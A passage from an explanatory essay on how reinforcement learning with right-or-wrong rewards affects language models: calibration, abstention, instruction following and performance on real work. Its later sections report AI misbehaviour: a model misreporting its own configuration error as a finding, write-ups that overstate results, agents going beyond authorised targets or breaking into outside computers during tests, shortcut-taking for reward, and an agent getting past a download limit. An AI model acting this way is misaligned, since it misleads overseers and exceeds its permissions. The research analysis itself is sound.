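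The rise in token confidence is also ambiguous. A model that consistently writes its solutions in one way will give its own words a high probability, whether or not the solutions are right. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a policy gets the maximum score whether it always gives one correct response or spreads its probability over many correct ones. The reward therefore allows probability to concentrate on one response but doesn't require it, although Ma and colleagues argue from the first case that such concentration is inevitable.

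### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR, an earlier method, adds a penalty to the reward based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the chance of being right is p, the average penalty for stating a confidence of s is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2,$$

which is smallest when s = p, so honest confidence pays best.

When both models had to state their confidence, accuracy on the 30-question exam was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering it. Over all five tests, though, accuracy was less than one percentage point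 lower with RLCR than with GRPO under the same conditions.

Their own method, DCPO, rewards the two parts of a response separately. The right-or-wrong reward changes only the probabilities of the solution's tokens, and a second reward changes only those of the confidence statement's tokens. The second reward depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target that combines the result of the attempt with the success rate of its group. If two of eight attempts are right and both parts of the target count equally, the target is 0.625 for a right attempt and 0.125 for a wrong one. DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with about a third of the calibration error. When the researchers removed the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled. The loss of calibration is therefore largely avoidable, at least in this one model.

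### Questions that have no answer

If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, a good response would ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, because they lack information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

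Two models that had learned to reason at length abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions. But both had learned by imitating written reasoning through SFT, so the drop doesn't show what outcome-based reward does. The Tülu 3 models provide better evidence because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the RLVR stage, but on questions with missing information it had already dropped sharply during SFT.

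Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of a right-or-wrong reward directly. They trained four models on competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. In the original version of one test problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The researchers removed the words "starting with 1", which makes other answers possible. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer is correct if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 fits the question equally well.

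Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable problems written by people before training, and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or fewer. All four rarely declined even before training, so the reward worsened an existing weakness.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell shows the result of ordinary training first, then that of training with this mixture.

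| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Competition questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model did not learn to decline to answer unless at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on the competition test, which has only 40 questions, and fell by five points or less on the other four mathematics tests.

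Expected scores help to explain why a larger share of unanswerable problems costs more accuracy. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, and a share u of them are. Saying "I don't know" earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Declining pays better when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

The threshold is 11% when a tenth of the problems are unanswerable, 43% when three tenths are, and 100% when half are. At 100%, a model that can't recognise unanswerable problems would do best to decline everything. In the experiment, accuracy usually fell as the unanswerable share rose to half, but the models still solved many problems, so they had learned to recognise at least some of the unanswerable ones.

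The mixture also led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decline 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues didn't test the model on answerable ones, so it may have become too cautious outside mathematics.

### An unused ability to notice missing information

Models that answer when they should abstain often seem to notice that something is wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed doubts in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Some of these doubts may be a habit, since one of the models had learned to write "Wait" and question itself on all kinds of problems. However, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones without indicating this in their answers. A prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models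 abstain more, with little increase in needless abstention, so the models still had some ability to abstain that they weren't using.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't fix the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more answerable problems. It abstained on unanswerable problems no more often in one test and less often in another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

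### Following instructions while solving a problem

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems to create a test called MathIF. A program can check whether a model followed each instruction, such as using no commas or writing everything in lower case. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of the problems. It also solved fewer problems with the instructions (64.3%) than without them (71.4%).

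Models followed the instructions less often when their reasoning was longer. When the researchers limited the length of the reasoning, the models followed instructions better but solved fewer problems, which suggests that length itself matters. Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. Instructions about the reasoning itself are even harder to follow. In *ReasonIF* (2025), no open model followed them in more than 25% of its reasoning texts.

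A possible cause is that the model attends less to the instruction by the time it writes the answer. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured the attention weights on the words that state each requirement, both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. During the answer, attention to those words was generally lower when reasoning made the model follow instructions less well, and often higher when reasoning helped. The study measured only attention weights, and because it compared reasoning with no reasoning, it doesn't show that attention keeps falling as reasoning gets longer.

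### Why the results on instructions conflict

Studies that compare models before and after training have produced conflicting results on whether instruction following gets worse. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss from reinforcement learning. Across 11 published models, scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following without mathematics problems, fell by an average of 0.2 points. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B-Base's IFEval score rose after training on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction.

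| Starting model | Training | IFEval (instructions alone) | MathIF (with a problem) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR on mathematics | +6.5 | +0.3 | Wei and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | +2.2 | −2.6 | Tang and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
| Eight pairs of Qwen2.5 models | SFT on written reasoning | −18.6 | −28.8 | Tang and colleagues |

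In every row, the model does worse when it also has to solve a problem. The difference for DeepScaleR is only about a dozen prompts on each test, and the two scores for Qwen3-8B-Base come from separate training runs, so the pattern across rows is more informative than the individual numbers.

The effect also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base had not yet learned to behave like an assistant, and mathematics training probably taught it some of that. Tang and colleagues compared 11 models that all started from DeepSeek models already trained to imitate long reasoning. Those starting models followed all the instructions on only 37% or 59% of IFEval prompts, depending on their size. The last row of the table suggests that imitation had already caused most of the decline in instruction following before reinforcement learning began. Even so, the three 7-billion-parameter models each lost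 2 to 3 points during reinforcement learning, while the eight smaller ones gained 0.6 on average.

Despite the gain on IFEval, the share of prompts on which Qwen3-8B-Base succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points after mathematics training. The model also either always succeeded or always failed on more prompts than before. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model and a second test.

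On MathIF, the share of Qwen3-8B-Base's responses that were both correct and followed all the instructions rose from 9.4% to 11.8% after training. Nearly all of the gain came from better mathematics. If solving the problem and following the instructions were independent, the trained model would do both in 0.472 × 0.253, or 11.9%, of its responses, which is close to the observed 11.8%. It therefore did not get more answers right by neglecting the instructions, but it did not get better at following them either.

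### What training on instructions does to mathematics

Following instructions can also be the rewarded task. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on instruction following alone. A second model judged each response against a checklist, and the reward was the share of items the response met. The IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Mathematics scores also rose, from 87.6% to 90.2% on MATH500 and from 35.7% to 40.0% on a competition exam.

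Wei and colleagues found that instruction training made Qwen3-8B-Base worse at mathematics. As training went on, the model increasingly began its responses with the answer instead of working through the problem, and it solved fewer competition problems even with 32 attempts. It solved more when the researchers forced it to begin with a step-by-step opening, so it still had some of the ability it seemed to have lost. But the new habit made further training on mathematics harder. After 20 steps, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts had fallen from 33.6% to 1.6%, which left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from.

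The starting models may explain part of this conflict. The Cohere model had already been through extensive SFT on mathematics and programming, so its tendency to work through problems step by step was probably harder to train away. Wei and colleagues first gave their model only a little SFT, on 50 step-by-step solutions, and it switched entirely to direct answers within 100 steps of instruction training.

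The type of reward may also matter. When Dash and colleagues replaced the checklist with exact rules like those Wei and colleagues used, the IFEval score rose further, to 88.9%, but the mathematics scores hardly changed, at 87.8% and 36.8%. The gain in mathematics may have come from the second model's broader judgement rather than from practice at following instructions.

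## Do today's leading models show this narrowing in real work?

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest systems of late 2026 are almost certainly much larger, and their developers train them on many more kinds of task. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on these systems, so the evidence comes from giving finished models realistic work and studying how they fail.

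### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

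Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against the requirements they set for employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

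The second round, in November, tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

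Relying on a first attempt resembles learned inattention, in which a good enough cue ends the search. An example from October is closer to Sutskever's story of the two bugs. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra noticed these failures but presented them as a key finding about what the models could do, without taking into account the limit it had set.

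However, the models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. Developers can easily build a checker for code but not for a well-chosen research question, so the models may simply have had little practice at judgement, which would count here as a skill they had not learned. In another failure, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics and still cluttered its chart with information that Epoch's designer mostly left out, which also doesn't look like narrow attention.

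*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026), describes a similar weakness in longer research projects. Models had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing, their best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

### Agents that overlook context

A computer-use agent is a model that operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether such agents notice when they should not simply carry on with a task. They call the failure to do so blind goal-directedness, and describe three forms of it:

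- The agent ignores context. For example, a user might ask it to send a file to a colleague without realising that the file contains someone's medical records.
- The agent guesses when a request is ambiguous, as when two files have the same name and the user wants one deleted.
- The agent pursues a goal that is contradictory or impossible.

They built 90 tasks of these kinds and gave them to nine leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The models showed blind goal-directedness at an average rate of 80.8%. Other language models graded the results and agreed with human graders 93.75% of the time. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, the rate would still be about 75%.

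This is the closest match to Sutskever's description of models as single-minded and unaware. But the tasks were designed to provoke the failure, so the rate doesn't show how often models fail this way in ordinary work. It also doesn't show what caused the failure. An agent that learned by imitating completed tasks might fail in the same way, because its examples would rarely show anyone stopping to ask a question.

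The nine models are also more than a year old. In one of its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra was also better at ordinary computer use, scoring 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark and taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. In these tests, the more capable agent was also better at staying within its limits.

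### Broad improvement

If reinforcement learning made models seriously narrow, they should struggle with varied work that has no answer key. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects of this kind, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with those Anthropic published when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2.

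| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best model in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

This improvement is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the models failed every task, until one considers how many requirements a job contains. Suppose a project has ten independent requirements, and the client accepts the work only if it meets all of them. A model that meets each one with probability r then succeeds with probability r<sup>10</sup>:

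$$0.692^{10} \approx 0.025, \qquad 0.915^{10} \approx 0.41.$$

Raising r from 69% to about 92% would account for the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. With an r of 82%, Fable 5.2's average score in Epoch's test, a model would complete only 14% of such projects, so it could easily fail every task in a small set. Real requirements aren't independent or equally difficult, but the calculation shows how a model can attend to most of what a job needs and still rarely complete it.

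The models have also improved at unfamiliar tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so their training data probably included a lot about it. Epoch therefore tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At its hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, compared with an estimated 95% for top human players.

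In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, but wrote that these gaps were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. If he is right, bugs that kept coming back were a problem with the models of 2025.

These models probably went through a great deal of reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that, judging by posts on Twitter, developers were spending more computing power on it than on pretraining. The gains therefore rule out the idea that such training inevitably makes a model worse at everything it doesn't reward. Training may still have narrowed these models in a relative sense, meaning that they would have noticed even more if their developers had trained them differently. The mathematics model that Yin and colleagues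 trained was narrow only in this sense.

### The call for less reinforcement learning

In 2026 some writers on AI safety argued that developers use too much reinforcement learning. They said that a model learns most from training problems at the edge of its ability, which it usually fails on the first try but may solve once in 64 tries, and that on such problems it has no effort to spare for anything that doesn't raise its score. Over time, they argued, the drive to complete the task displaces the model's concern for the user's intentions and its developer's rules. As evidence, the writers cited incidents in which models broke into other organisations' computers while trying to complete a test.

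A calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at any problem earn the reward through a shortcut. If another 24% succeed without one, shortcuts make up one in 25 rewarded attempts. On a problem where only 0.5% succeed without a shortcut, shortcuts make up two in three, so training mostly reinforces the shortcut. GPT-5 mini's behavior fits this pattern, since it took most of its shortcuts on the hardest of the train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used.

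One proposed remedy is to use easier problems that the model solves about once in four tries. Another is to train small specialist models heavily and keep the largest general model closer to its pretrained state.

Critics reply that determination also makes the models useful. One user asked Claude Fable to find out how a video game feature worked. No one had explained it online, and a less determined model would have reported that nobody knew. Claude Fable found the game's decompiled source code, got past a download limit and worked out the answer.

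It also seems that nobody has measured how much damage harder problems do to a leading model relative to how much they teach it. Suppose a hard problem teaches a model ten times as much as an easy one but does a hundred times as much damage. A developer could then reach the same ability with ten times as many easy problems and a tenth of the damage. If the hard problem did only five times as much, using easy problems instead would double the damage.

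The incidents are also weak evidence about what models attend to. A model that breaks a rule to get a higher score may have noticed the rule and ignored it, whereas the agents tested by Shayegani and colleagues often seem to have missed what mattered. Closing loopholes in the training tasks might stop models from ignoring rules without helping them notice what matters.

### Why released models can't settle the cause

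Both sides compare models that differ in many ways at once. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A new model may have been trained on more text and on different tasks with different rewards, and any of these changes could make it more or less likely to overlook something. The leading laboratories don't publish matched versions of their models trained without reinforcement learning.

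A model's score can depend on its harness, also called scaffolding, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness, but 63% with the standard one. The Center for AI Safety also used stronger scaffolding for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 than for the first models it tested, so their gains can't be attributed to training alone.

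Comparing models from different companies doesn't help much either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities, but Fable did 17 points better on Epoch's real work, so benchmark scores evidently don't determine how well a model does a job. OpenAI may have chosen training tasks closer to the benchmarks, its rewards may have narrowed Astra's focus, or Anthropic may have had better pretraining data. Lee found a similar difference in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Different training tasks or different pretraining could explain that too.

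### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Sutskever's two explanations, the reward and the choice of training tasks, call for different remedies. If the choice of tasks causes the problem, developers can build a wider range of them, which is one of the options Patel raised in the interview. More variety would not fix the problem if the reward causes it.

A laboratory could test Sutskever's conjecture against his rival explanation by training four copies of one pretrained model. Two copies would train on tasks modelled on public benchmarks, and two on tasks drawn from ordinary work. Within each pair, one copy would receive outcome-based reward and the other would imitate worked solutions to the same tasks. All four would then do new jobs in which one detail, such as a note in a shared folder, should change the result. The invented figures below show how often each copy would notice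 the detail, first if the conjecture were right and then if the rival explanation were.

| | Benchmark-like tasks | Tasks from ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based reward | 50% / 50% | 50% / 70% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 70% / 50% | 70% / 70% |

The difference could come from the training method (the conjecture), from the tasks (the rival explanation), or partly from each. Yin and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment, but they didn't measure whether the model noticed things that nobody had mentioned.

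Each job should have a second version without the important detail, since a model that always stops to ask questions would otherwise look attentive. The researchers should compare the copies at equal skill on the trained tasks, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, and use the same harness for all of them. If the people who wrote the worked solutions commented on unexpected details, the copies trained to imitate them would learn to do the same, and the experiment would exaggerate the harm done by the reward. Training another copy with a reward for the quality of its whole response would help to check for this. When a copy misses a detail, the researchers should ask it to look for anything that might change the task, which would show whether it had lost the ability to notice such details or just wasn't using it.

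The test would also need about 385 jobs for each copy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 60%. With 90 jobs, the number of tasks Shayegani and colleagues used, it could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.
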